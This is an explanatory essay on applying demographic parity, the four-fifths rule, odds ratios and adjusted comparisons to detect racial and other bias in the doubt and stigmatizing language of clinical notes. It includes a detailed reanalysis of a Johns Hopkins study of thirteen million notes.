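# Demographic parity as a test for bias in the language of medical records

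## What demographic parity asks of the language in medical records

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion from statistics and machine learning. It requires that an outcome, such as a loan offer or a job interview, go to the same share of people in every group compared. Researchers have also applied it to medical records, where the outcome is an undesirable one. Software flags wording that may be biased against the patient. If it flags 18% of the notes about one racial group and 15% of the notes about another, the notes fail strict parity, but the reason for the difference still needs to be interpreted.

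Two invented sentences about the same patient show the kind of wording at issue:

> Ms. L. has had stabbing pain in her left side since Sunday.
>
> Ms. L. claims she has had stabbing pain in her left side since Sunday.

The symptom, side and day are the same in both sentences, but the first presents the pain as a fact and the second presents it as something the next reader might want to check. "Claims" is doubt language, wording that casts uncertainty on what the patient reports. Replacing it with "reports" would reduce the doubt but not remove it. Words like "reports" are evidentials, the weaker form of doubt language, which attribute a statement to the speaker without endorsing it. For this reason, *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching the ethics of documentation, recommends that medical students compare "with 10/10 pain" and "stating he has 10/10 pain".

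Doubt language is one kind of stigmatizing language, which also includes wording that blames, labels or belittles. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) give "substance abuser" as an example of a label, "noncompliant" as an example of blame, and "combative" as a word that makes a distressed patient sound dangerous.

The wording of a note matters because many people may read it later. *Disparities in documentation*, a study of 12,238 encounters, found that negative descriptions of a patient were twice as likely as positive ones to persist in later encounters. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 366 medical students either a neutral or a stigmatizing version of a case of opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing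 version chose less effective treatment, although the wording accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their choices. Spoken language has similar effects. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) had 169 trainees listen to recorded handoffs, the briefings clinicians give when they pass patients to a colleague. Biased versions left the trainees with less positive attitudes toward the patients. Their recall of clinical facts was 88% after biased versions and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that chance could explain. When the biased version blamed the patient, recall was 77%, compared with 93% for the neutral version.

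Some readers of medical records are now programs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine large language models invented cases in which the vital signs and laboratory results stayed fixed and only the wording changed. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward less aggressive care, and wording that expressed doubt changed their treatment choices more than wording that blamed or belittled. Patients read their notes too, because the 21st Century Cures Act gives Americans free online access to them, as *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* explains.

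None of this establishes that the clinician who wrote "claims" was prejudiced. The wrong that most worries researchers here is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker less credibility because of prejudice about who they are. *Medical misogyny*, in its account of Fricker, points out that the hearer may lose too, by missing out on knowledge. In a clinic, that knowledge might be of a symptom. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to clinicians who are less ready to believe some patients than others. But testimonial injustice requires prejudice, which a single note seldom reveals. The clinician may have written "claims" because Ms. L. had given two different dates. Researchers compare many notes across groups to try to get around this difficulty.

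### From flagged words to a flagged rate

The comparison needs a detector to flag notes, which can be either a word list or a trained model. A word list flags every note that contains one of its entries. Anyone can inspect the list, but it ignores context, so an entry for "refused" will flag a note whether a patient refused surgery or an insurer refused to pay for it. A trained model learns from sentences that people have labelled. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which Sun and colleagues chose fifteen descriptors, such as "agitated" and "refused", and trained a model to classify the sentences around them as negative, positive or out of context. Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, released models and data for a similar task. Xavier,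 Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two general-purpose Llama models on 3,643 notes and scored them against human annotators.

Studies often omit that last step, the scoring. Of the nine studies in the review by Barcelona and colleagues, which ran to April 2022, four used language-processing software and only one measured how accurately the software detected stigmatizing language.

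Flagged language is whatever the detector marks, whether or not it is stigmatizing. The amount varies widely between studies. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (2025), a comparison of word lists, cites one study that found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of its notes and another that found it in 18.4%. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a third that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. The detectors explain only part of the spread, because hospitals and note types also differ. Still, a flagged rate doesn't mean much by itself. A parity check compares rates from the same detector.

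Demographic parity compares rates, so the language must first be reduced to a yes or no for each note or patient. The simplest rule flags a note if it contains at least one listed word. In *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023) flagged patients instead of notes. They counted the words of each type in all of a patient's notes, divided by the number of records, and flagged the patient if the result exceeded a tenth of the highest value for any patient, a fraction they describe as arbitrary.

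Whether the test counts notes or patients can change its result. Suppose every note has a 10% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others, and one such note is enough to flag the patient. A patient with one note then has a 10% chance of being flagged, and a patient with five notes has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). A group that visits more often will have a larger share of its patients flagged even if clinicians write about everyone in the same way.

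### The criterion and its measures

The flagged rate of a group is the share of its notes, or of its patients, that the detector flags. Demographic parity requires that this rate be the same in every group:

P(flag | group a) = P(flag | group b)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a flag given that the patient belongs to group a. The criterion is also called statistical parity. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) explains that it is called independence too, because the outcome is statistically independent of the group when the criterion is met.

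Real rates are never exactly equal, so researchers measure how far apart they are. The parity difference is one group's flagged rate minus the other's, and the parity ratio is one rate divided by the other. Here are invented counts for two groups of patients, whose notes come from an emergency department and a clinic:

| Flagged notes | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
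| Clinic | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All notes | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Demographic parity concerns only the bottom row. The parity difference is 3 percentage points, and the parity ratio is 18/15, or 1.2 (0.83 with the lower rate on top). Counting the unflagged notes instead (82% and 85%) gives a difference of the same size, but the ratio becomes 82/85, or 0.96, which looks much closer to equality.

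Whether a 3-point difference violates parity depends on the tolerance, which is how far from equality the researcher will accept. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) says that statistical parity holds "up to bias ε" if the outcomes of the two groups differ by no more than ε. For a yes/no flag, this means that the parity difference, ignoring its sign, is at most ε. The invented notes satisfy parity if ε is 5 points and violate it if ε is 2 points. Others set the tolerance on the ratio of the two rates, most often with the four-fifths threshold, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one.

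The idea predates its use in machine learning. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), researchers on educational and employment tests, who often had race in mind, developed fairness criteria between 1966 and 1976 that are mathematically identical to modern ones. This work had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, with no clear view of when to prefer one criterion over another. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) cites papers from 2009 onward in which computer scientists measured discrimination by the difference between groups' rates.

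Dwork and colleagues are usually cited for the criterion today, although they argued that it is inadequate as a notion of fairness. They gave three cases in which parity holds but individuals still get blatantly unfair treatment. An organization may overlook a group's most talented students because it does not know that the group steers them into a different field. A firm may deliberately pick unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. Parity for a group also does not imply parity for its subsets, so an advertiser can reach equal shares of two groups while choosing very different people within each.

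The point about subsets bears most directly on medical notes. A single-attribute check compares patients by race alone or by sex alone. Women and men can have equal flagged rates even when the rate for Black women is high, if a low rate for other women offsets it. An intersectional check compares groups defined by several attributes at once. Its formal versions include differential fairness and subgroup fairness.

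Dwork and colleagues' preferred remedy was to require similar treatment for similar individuals, which depends on an agreed measure of similarity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates what such a rule adds with a small hiring example. A third of the men and a third of the women get a positive decision, so parity holds, yet some applicants fare worse than others who closely resemble them. Andrews and colleagues object more bluntly that clinicians who treat both groups equally badly still satisfy parity, because the rates are equal.

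### Three neighbouring measures

Conditional parity requires equal flagged rates among patients who are alike in stated respects, such as diagnosis or department. The invented notes satisfy conditional parity but violate strict demographic parity. Within each department the two groups have the same rate, but group A has a higher rate overall because a larger share of its notes comes from the emergency department, where flags are more common. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020), which credits the term "conditional parity" to Ritov and colleagues, shows the same difference in university admissions, where independence from gender overall and independence within each department can be quite different requirements.

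Equalized odds requires a detector to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. The true-positive rate is the share of stigmatizing notes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless notes that it flags. Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. Unlike a parity check, a test of equalized odds requires notes that people have read and labelled.

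The odds ratio is the odds of a flag in one group divided by the odds in another. A group's odds are its number of flagged notes divided by its number of unflagged ones. For the invented notes, the odds ratio is (180/820) / (120/680), or 1.24. Medical studies report this measure most often, usually adjusted with a statistical model that holds other recorded differences between patients constant. An adjusted odds ratio is therefore closer to conditional parity than to demographic parity.

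Odds ratios can also sound more dramatic than differences in rates. Barcelona and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues found Black patients had 2.54 times the adjusted odds of a negative descriptor in their records, and that Black race was associated with 5.6 additional negative notes per 100 patients. Flagged rates of roughly 4% and 9.6% would produce both figures. Neither figure is misleading, but a reader who sees only the odds ratio will get a different impression from one who sees only the difference.

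### Judging the clinicians or judging the detector

A parity check on medical notes can test either the clinicians who wrote the notes or the detector that flags them, and published work does not always distinguish the two. In a test of clinicians, the detector is the measuring tool, and a gap in flagged rates is supposed to reflect a gap in how clinicians write. A test of the detector is like an ordinary audit of a hiring or lending algorithm, where the worry is that the software treats groups differently.

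A gap in flag rates between groups can mean that the notes are biased and the detector is accurate. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if the truth differs between groups. Suppose clinicians write stigmatizing notes more often about Black patients. An accurate detector will then flag a larger share of those patients' notes. A detector that flags equal shares must be either missing stigmatizing notes about Black patients or flagging harmless notes about other patients.

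Yeom and Tschantz showed that when a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most 1 − d/2, where d is the difference between the groups' true rates. If 30% of the notes about one group are stigmatizing and 10% of the notes about the other are, d is 0.2, and no detector that satisfies parity can average better than 90%. This limit matters little when the true difference is small, but when the difference is large, requiring parity would make the detector useless for finding it.

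So I think an evaluation of the detector should include equalized odds and not rely on demographic parity.

Judging the clinicians also depends on the detector, because the flagged rate reflects both how often stigmatizing wording occurs and how often the detector errs. If the detector raises more false alarms in one group, it can create a gap even where clinicians write about the groups alike. If it misses more stigmatizing wording in the group that clinicians write about worse, it can hide a real gap and make the resulting parity falsely reassuring.

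### The assumption of equal rates

Even if the detector makes no errors, a gap is evidence of bias only if we assume that the rates would be equal without bias. Yeom and Tschantz take a general version of this assumption, called "We're All Equal", from Friedler and colleagues. It holds that groups do not differ in the attribute that is truly relevant to the decision, whatever the recorded data suggest. Yeom and Tschantz show that someone who believes this should test for demographic parity, while someone who believes that the recorded data reflect the truth should prefer equalized odds.

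The relevant attribute depends on whether the test is applied to the detector or to the clinicians. For the detector, it is whether a note really contains stigmatizing wording. For the clinicians, it is how often a patient's conduct or account would lead a fair-minded clinician to write the words on the list, which is harder to observe.

The assumption that groups should have equal rates is reasonable where a neutral wording was available. Huang and colleagues built their experiment on pairs of harsher and more neutral wordings. In one pair, the first version calls a man "intermittently noncompliant" with his diuretics, while the second says he is unable to take them consistently. Both mention his difficulty in getting to the pharmacy. If no clinical fact requires the harsher version, its proper rate is zero in every group, so the rates should be equal. But the two versions don't always report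 the same facts. In another pair, "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" becomes "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", which changes the frequency and omits the fact that the pills ran out.

Custom explains why milder words such as "denies" and "complains" are common in medical records, but not why they are more common in notes about some groups than others. Clinicians have used these words for nearly 200 years, as *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* notes, and may not hear anything disparaging in them. But a habit that had nothing to do with the patient should show up about equally often for everyone, and the study found doubt language more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients.

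The case for expecting equal rates is strongest when the patients being compared are alike. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) compares hospital patients just above and just below the cutoff for obesity. Their health does not change at the cutoff, so stigmatizing language should be equally common in both groups' records, but it rose at the cutoff among the most stigmatizing providers. Comparing all Black patients with all White patients in a hospital does not ensure that the two groups are alike in health.

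Groups of patients differ in their illnesses, their departments and the staff who write about them, which counts against the assumption. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025), a study of intensive-care notes, found doubt markers at a 25% higher rate in notes about men than in notes about women, the reverse of what earlier research had found. It suggests that alcohol- and substance-related conditions may be more frequent among men and may attract more doubt. The same study found stigmatizing labels at 1.16 times the rate for Black patients compared with White patients, and for this gap it cites earlier findings of bias among providers. Both explanations may well be correct, but differences in diagnosis could in principle explain either gap, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation fits which gap. Nurses also used doubt markers at 1.46 times the rate of physicians,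 so a group with a larger share of nurses' notes would have a higher rate even if every writer treated all patients alike.

The assumption can also fail in a way that hides bias. If one group's accounts give clinicians less reason for doubt, but clinicians doubt both groups equally often, the rates will match despite the bias against that group.

Conditional parity probably solves this problem when the comparison is within a department or type of note. Comparing within a diagnosis is more difficult, because clinicians make the diagnoses. If they are quicker to record a substance use disorder for Black patients, a comparison within that diagnosis hides part of the bias it was meant to measure. These adjustments matter little for a word such as "junkie", since no mix of diagnoses would justify using it. For "reports" or "refused", on wards whose patients differ in many ways, a gap in unadjusted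 rates is a reason to read the notes.

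## Thirteen million notes at Johns Hopkins: the same rates can pass or fail

In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University collected 13,065,081 notes about 1,537,587 patients. With a sample this large, a gap in flagged rates is unlikely to be an accident of which notes they happened to collect, as it may be in a small study. They found doubt language more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, and they published counts detailed enough for a parity check. Whether the notes pass depends partly on choices unrelated to how clinicians write.

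The notes date from January 2016 to October 2023. A total of 12,027 attending physicians, trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote them at five hospitals and a network of clinics in the mid-Atlantic United States. These clinicians worked in emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, or obstetrics and gynecology. Beach and colleagues left out nurses' notes, because nurses in this health system mostly fill in templates.

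### What the detector flagged

A clinician can doubt that a patient is sincere or that the patient is competent to give an accurate account, and the researchers chose terms for each. The terms for sincerity were all forms of "claims", "insists" and "adamant", along with any mention of drug seeking, malingering or secondary gain (a benefit, such as sick pay, that a patient might get from being ill). The terms for competence were descriptions of the patient as a "historian", clinicians' word for a patient giving their own medical history. A "poor" or "inconsistent" historian counted as undermining credibility, and a "good" or "reliable" one as supporting it. Sincerity has no supporting terms, since clinicians don't usually record that a patient told the truth.

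The researchers left out evidentials such as "reports", and quotation marks around a patient's words, because clinicians often use both without meaning to express doubt. Their results therefore cover only more explicit expressions of doubt.

The meaning of even explicit words depends on context. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on the patient, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" makes him sound demanding. A word list would flag both, so the team used a trained model, which Harrigian and colleagues describe in more detail. At least two reviewers labelled 2,337 excerpts that contained a credibility term, and they agreed closely (0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team trained ClinicalBERT, a language model adapted to medical text, on most of these excerpts. Its overall accuracy was 92%, and its macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to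 0.89. Macro-F1 is lowered by both missed passages and false alarms, and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

The model flagged 106,523 notes (0.82%) as undermining the patient's credibility and 33,706 (0.26%) as supporting it. Each percentage below is the published count divided by the number of notes about that group. The study's adjusted odds ratios, in parentheses, compare each group with White patients.

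| Language in the note | White | Black | Hispanic/Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining credibility | 0.72% | 1.09% (1.29) | 0.56% (0.99) | 0.43% (0.85) |
| Undermining sincerity | 0.42% | 0.65% (1.16) | 0.33% (0.88) | 0.22% (0.74) |
| Undermining competence | 0.33% | 0.56% (1.50) | 0.33% (1.20) | 0.24% (0.95) |
| Supporting credibility | 0.27% | 0.20% (0.82) | 0.41% (0.95) | 0.30% (1.30) |

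The paper prints slightly different percentages in the top row, 0.76% for White patients and 1.18% for Black patients. The figure for White patients must be too high if the denominator is the stated 7,439,604 notes, because language undermining sincerity and language undermining competence add up to only 0.75% of those notes, even if no note contained both. The counts are a better basis for a parity check because they agree with the totals elsewhere in the paper.

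Beach and colleagues found that every term except drug or narcotic seeking, when analyzed separately, had higher adjusted odds of appearing in notes about Black patients than in notes about other patients. They suspect that clinicians recognize the stereotype and so avoid writing "drug-seeking" about Black patients. A detector limited to that phrase would have shown a gap in the opposite direction.

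The gap in supporting language is also ambiguous. Clinicians were more likely to call Asian patients good historians, which may reflect favourable treatment or, as the researchers suggest, surprise at hearing a clear account when they expected a language barrier. Demographic parity would require equal rates either way, but the reason for wanting them would be different.

### Two verdicts from one set of counts

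Beach and colleagues did not test for demographic parity. Their counts give the following result:

White patients: 53,616 / 7,439,604 = 0.72%

Black patients: 45,536 / 4,162,957 = 1.09%

Parity ratio: 0.72 / 1.09 = 0.66

The ratio for flagged notes is 0.66, which fails the four-fifths threshold by a wide margin (the printed percentages give 0.64, which also fails). The ratio for unflagged notes passes easily. They make up 99.28% of the notes about White patients and 98.91% of the notes about Black patients, so the ratio is 0.996, or nearly 1.

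The second calculation is arguably the more literal use of the threshold. The threshold comes from hiring, where the ratio compares the shares of applicants who get something they want. For a patient, the wanted outcome is a note without doubt language. Someone who entered the Johns Hopkins data into fairness software and correctly named this as the favourable outcome would get 0.996.

This version of the test was almost certain to pass. When the detector flags less than 20% of every group's notes, every group's unflagged rate is above 80%, so the ratio between any two of those rates must be above 0.8. At Johns Hopkins, the ratio would have fallen below 0.8 only if clinicians had used doubt language in more than 20.6% of the notes about Black patients, nearly 29 times the rate for White patients. For language this rare, only the ratio of flagged rates can reveal a disparity.

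That ratio, though, doesn't show how many notes are involved. The parity difference is 0.37 percentage points, or between three and four extra flagged notes per thousand. If the detector had flagged notes about Black patients at the same rate as notes about White patients, it would have flagged about 15,500 fewer of them over nearly eight years. But a test that allows a fixed difference can be as easy to pass as one based on the ratio of unflagged notes. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a hospital could use doubt language in 0.1% of the notes about one group and 1% of the notes about another and still pass.

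The odds ratio avoids the problem of choosing an outcome, which is a good reason for medical researchers to report it. By the counts, the odds of a flag are 1.52 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The odds of no flag are 1/1.52, or 0.66, times as high, so the two ratios give the same information.

The gap could come from errors by the detector, but the researchers think it unlikely that the detector was less accurate for one racial group than another. They also argue that equal error rates would make the real disparity look smaller. They do not report accuracy by race, so equal accuracy remains an assumption. That assumption would have to be badly wrong for false alarms alone to explain the gap. At least a third of the flagged notes about Black patients would have to be false alarms, even if none of those about White patients were.

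Whether the rates pass also depends on which groups are compared. The flagged rate for Asian patients is 0.40 times the rate for Black patients and 0.60 times the rate for White patients. Both gaps are larger than the one between White and Black patients, and all three violate strict parity. Few people would take the gap between Asian and White patients as evidence of prejudice against White patients. Beach and colleagues suggest instead that clinicians may have more superficial conversations with patients they perceive as foreign, and so get fewer chances to suspect them of insincerity. If so, the lower rate could come from worse care.

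### Where the four-fifths threshold came from

The 80% figure began as a compromise. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California's 1972 guidance on employee selection. They found no official justification for the number, only an anecdotal account in which one camp wanted 70% and another wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test as the first step, but they knew the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out, so they settled on a calculation anyone could do.

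Four federal agencies adopted the threshold in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate below the threshold as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excluded that group. The employer then had to justify the procedure. Watkins and Chen write that the threshold met a practical need, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year and had to decide which to pursue first.

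The agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and allowed exceptions. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on few applicants. Courts have generally refused to treat the threshold as decisive.

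By late 2026 the federal government was abandoning it. An executive order of April 2025, quoted in a rule in the Federal Register (2026), made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than others, even without proof of intent to discriminate. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines, which were still in effect, were unlawful and unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Labor Department repealed its rules for federal contractors, which had included the Guidelines, effective October 26, according to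 HR Daily Advisor.

The EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines matters most to private employers. The agency's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In October the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescission would not end disparate-impact liability, because the liability does not depend on the Guidelines. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can be one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose.

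The Guidelines never applied to the wording of medical notes. The threshold reached fairness research largely because computer scientists turned it into a general metric and named it "disparate impact", after the whole body of law. Watkins and Chen object that the metric leaves out nearly everything a court would consider, including whether the comparison groups are appropriate, whether the practice caused the gap and whether there was a good reason for it. Six of the seven software toolkits they examined suggested an 80% threshold. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested none, and they found a data scientist who had therefore borrowed one from another toolkit. Andrews and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 in their study of intensive-care notes.

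Watkins and Chen also discuss the reversal that produced 0.66 and 0.996 at Johns Hopkins. Someone has to decide which outcome counts as the good one, and swapping "yes" and "no" generally changes the ratio. In hiring, the choice usually seems obvious. Researchers studying doubt language count the bad outcome because it is the one they are looking for, so they can easily apply the 80% threshold without noticing that in hiring it applies to the good outcome.

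An auditor with hundreds of hospital departments to examine could still use the four-fifths threshold to decide where to start reading, which is close to how the EEOC used it. The threshold is much less suited to showing that a department's notes are fair.

### Rare words and common words

A parity ratio also depends on how often the detector flags anything. In a hiring example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer who hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths threshold with a ratio of 0.75, while an employer who hires 90% and 73% passes with 0.81. The gap is half a percentage point at the first employer and 17 points at the second. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

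For flagged notes, the effect is easiest to see by fixing the odds ratio and changing only the base rate, meaning how common flagged language is. If *p* is the lower of two groups' flagged rates and *OR* is the odds ratio between the groups, with the higher odds on top, then

parity ratio = (1 + (*OR* − 1) × *p*) / *OR*

When flagged language is very rare, *p* is close to zero and the parity ratio is close to 1/*OR*. As *p* rises toward 100%, the parity ratio rises toward 1. Here are the results for an odds ratio of 1.3, close to the study's adjusted figure for Black patients:

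| Lower flagged rate | Higher flagged rate | Difference | Ratio of flagged notes | Ratio of unflagged notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 12.6% | 2.6 points | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 35.8% | 5.8 points | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 75.2% | 5.2 points | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 92.1% | 2.1 points | 0.98 | 0.79 |

With flagged notes as the outcome, this odds ratio fails the four-fifths threshold only when the lower flagging rate is under about 13%. With unflagged notes as the outcome, it fails only when that rate is above about 83%. Between those rates it passes with either outcome, even though the differences there are the largest in the table. An odds ratio of 1.25 or less passes at any base rate.

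This gives whoever builds the detector a good deal of influence over whether the records pass. If a researcher adds a very common word to the list, and its odds ratio between groups is the same as for the other words, the flagged rate rises and a failing ratio may become a passing one, with no change in how anyone writes. The opposite can happen when a researcher narrows the list to remove false alarms. Beach and colleagues had good reasons for leaving out evidentials, but the resulting low base rate makes their data more likely to fail a ratio test than data from a broader search with the same odds ratio.

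Significance tests do not settle the matter either. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from ten. Both fail the four-fifths threshold, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the other direction. A significance test helps here because it shows how easily chance could have produced the gap. It helps much less with millions of notes. If the Johns Hopkins notes were independent, a gap between rates of 0.72% and 0.74% would be statistically significant. They are not independent, since the same clinicians wrote repeatedly about the same patients, so a gap would have to be somewhat larger to be significant. Even so, almost any gap large enough to matter would be significant, so the argument has to depend on the gap's size.

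### Crude and adjusted results

Strict demographic parity uses crude rates, which compare the groups as they are. The notes about Black and White patients at Johns Hopkins differ in many ways besides race:

| Share of each group's notes | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 9.5% | 17.6% |
| Written by a trainee | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| Patient insured by Medicaid | 7.2% | 26.2% |
| Recorded substance use disorder | 9.3% | 16.6% |
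| Recorded severe mental illness | 4.8% | 7.7% |

Beach and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to adjust for these differences. Their crude odds ratio for Black compared with White patients was 1.55, slightly higher than the 1.52 from the counts, perhaps because their model accounts for repeated notes by one clinician about one patient. Adjusting for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter reduced the ratio to 1.46. Also adjusting for the two diagnoses, the department and the type of clinician reduced it to 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.32.

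The recorded differences between patients accounted for nearly half of the excess odds, but the remaining disparity is still substantial. If the flagged rate for White patients stays at 0.72%, an odds ratio of 1.29 implies a rate of 0.93% for Black patients and a parity ratio of 0.78, which narrowly fails the four-fifths threshold.

For Black patients, adjustment changes the size of the gap but not its direction. For Hispanic patients, it can change whether the rates pass. Their crude flagged rate for all undermining language is 0.78 times the rate for White patients, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the adjusted odds ratio is 0.99, meaning almost equal odds. The reverse happens for language undermining competence, such as "poor historian". The crude rates are almost identical, at about 0.33% in each group, and pass any reasonable tolerance, but the adjusted odds ratio is 1.20 (confidence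 interval 1.13 to 1.27).

Beach and colleagues attribute this second reversal mainly to age. The average age in notes about Hispanic patients is 39.7, compared with 56.5 in notes about White patients. A pair of invented groups shows how age could hide a gap, if clinicians more often describe older patients as poor historians:

| Flagged notes per 10,000 | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 25 | 30 |
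| Older patients | 40 | 48 |
| All patients | 35.5 | 35.4 |

At each age, clinicians call Hispanic patients poor historians 20% more often than White patients. But 70% of the notes about White patients concern older people, compared with 30% of the notes about Hispanic patients. Because clinicians use the label more often for older patients, the overall rates are practically the same, and a crude parity check would find no disparity.

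(The crude odds ratios that the paper prints for Hispanic patients are less reliable than its counts. For supporting language, it prints 0.89 where the counts give 1.53, which points the other way. For undermining competence, it prints 0.84 where the counts give 0.99.)

In the invented example, the case for adjusting for age is strong. Clinicians don't decide a patient's age, and comparing patients of similar ages comes closer to testing whether clinicians treat like patients alike. The case for adjusting for department is nearly as strong, as the earlier example of emergency and clinic notes showed.

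A diagnosis of substance use disorder is a harder case. The researchers adjusted for it because it was associated with both race and doubt language. Suppose that clinicians use doubt language in 3% of notes about patients with the diagnosis and 0.6% of other notes, whatever the patient's race. Given how often the diagnosis was recorded for each group at Johns Hopkins, the flagged rates would be 1.00% for Black patients and 0.82% for White patients. Adjusting for the diagnosis would remove this entire gap of 0.18 percentage points, which is a little under half the size of the real one.

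If the diagnoses are accurate, adjustment should remove the whole gap, since the clinicians in this example make no distinction by race among patients with the same condition. But suppose that substance use disorders are equally common in both groups, and that clinicians are quicker to suspect them in Black patients and record the suspicion as a diagnosis. The flagged rates would be the same, and adjustment would again remove the whole gap, even though bias caused it. Nothing in the flagged rates or the diagnoses distinguishes the two situations. Telling them apart would require evidence about the diagnoses themselves, such as a blind review of the records behind them.

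In the example, clinicians doubt patients with a substance use disorder five times as often as other patients. Some of that doubt may be justified, but even if the diagnoses are accurate, some may be prejudice against people who use drugs, which would affect a larger share of Black patients. An analysis that holds the diagnosis constant is not designed to detect that prejudice.

Raghavan and Kim point out that a parity test in hiring can serve as a check on biased performance records because it does not use them. Many other measures of fairness compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, such as whether an employee performed well, so they inherit the bias if past managers judged one group unfairly. Similarly, the crude rates of doubt language do not depend on whether anyone diagnosed the patients fairly, but they also reflect every innocent difference between the groups, which is why Beach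 and colleagues adjusted them.

Adjusting for insurance can hide part of the gap even when insurance is recorded correctly. If clinicians doubt patients on Medicaid more than others, Black patients will be doubted more, since Medicaid covers a much larger share of them. Holding insurance constant removes this part of the gap, which is appropriate for testing whether clinicians respond to race itself but not for finding out which patients are doubted more. The same applies to adjusting for whether a trainee wrote the note, if trainees use more doubt language and the hospital gives them more of its Black patients.

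The crude ratio of 0.66 and the adjusted odds ratio of 1.29 therefore measure different things, and an audit should report both. Neither is necessarily the true amount of bias, which could be even smaller than the adjusted figure suggests, because the regression controlled only for variables the researchers had recorded and included. They had no data on the clinicians' age, race or gender, and they did not adjust for the length of the notes, although a longer note is more likely to contain a word like "claims".

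## Hospital admission notes: who wrote them, how long they are and which words count

In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, Courtney Lee and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania adjusted for note length, which Beach and colleagues did not. They also checked whether the gap between Black and White patients came from the habits of particular clinicians, differences between hospitals or a general difference in writing style. The gap remained after every check. But their search counted everyday words such as "denies" and "reports" and flagged 71.0% of the notes, compared with 0.82% at Johns Hopkins.

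A clinician writes an admission note when a patient enters the hospital, and colleagues rely on it for the rest of the stay. Lee and colleagues analyzed 54,936 of these notes, one per stay, signed by 1,249 clinicians at three hospitals between January 2018 and February 2023.

The researchers started with 62 terms that can signal how certain a writer is. They found 33 of them in a public database of intensive-care records from Boston, read 25 examples of each, and kept the 13 that expressed doubt or attribution in at least 80% of the examples. They did not repeat this check on the Pennsylvania notes, so a fifth or more of the matches there could express neither (for example, "reports" meaning documents).

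| Term | Share of notes containing it |
|---|---|
| Denies | 42.1% |
| Reports | 42.0% |
| States | 20.8% |
| Endorses | 11.8% |
| Per patient | 7.5% |
| Complains | 5.4% |
| Believes | 0.68% |
| Claims | 0.27% |

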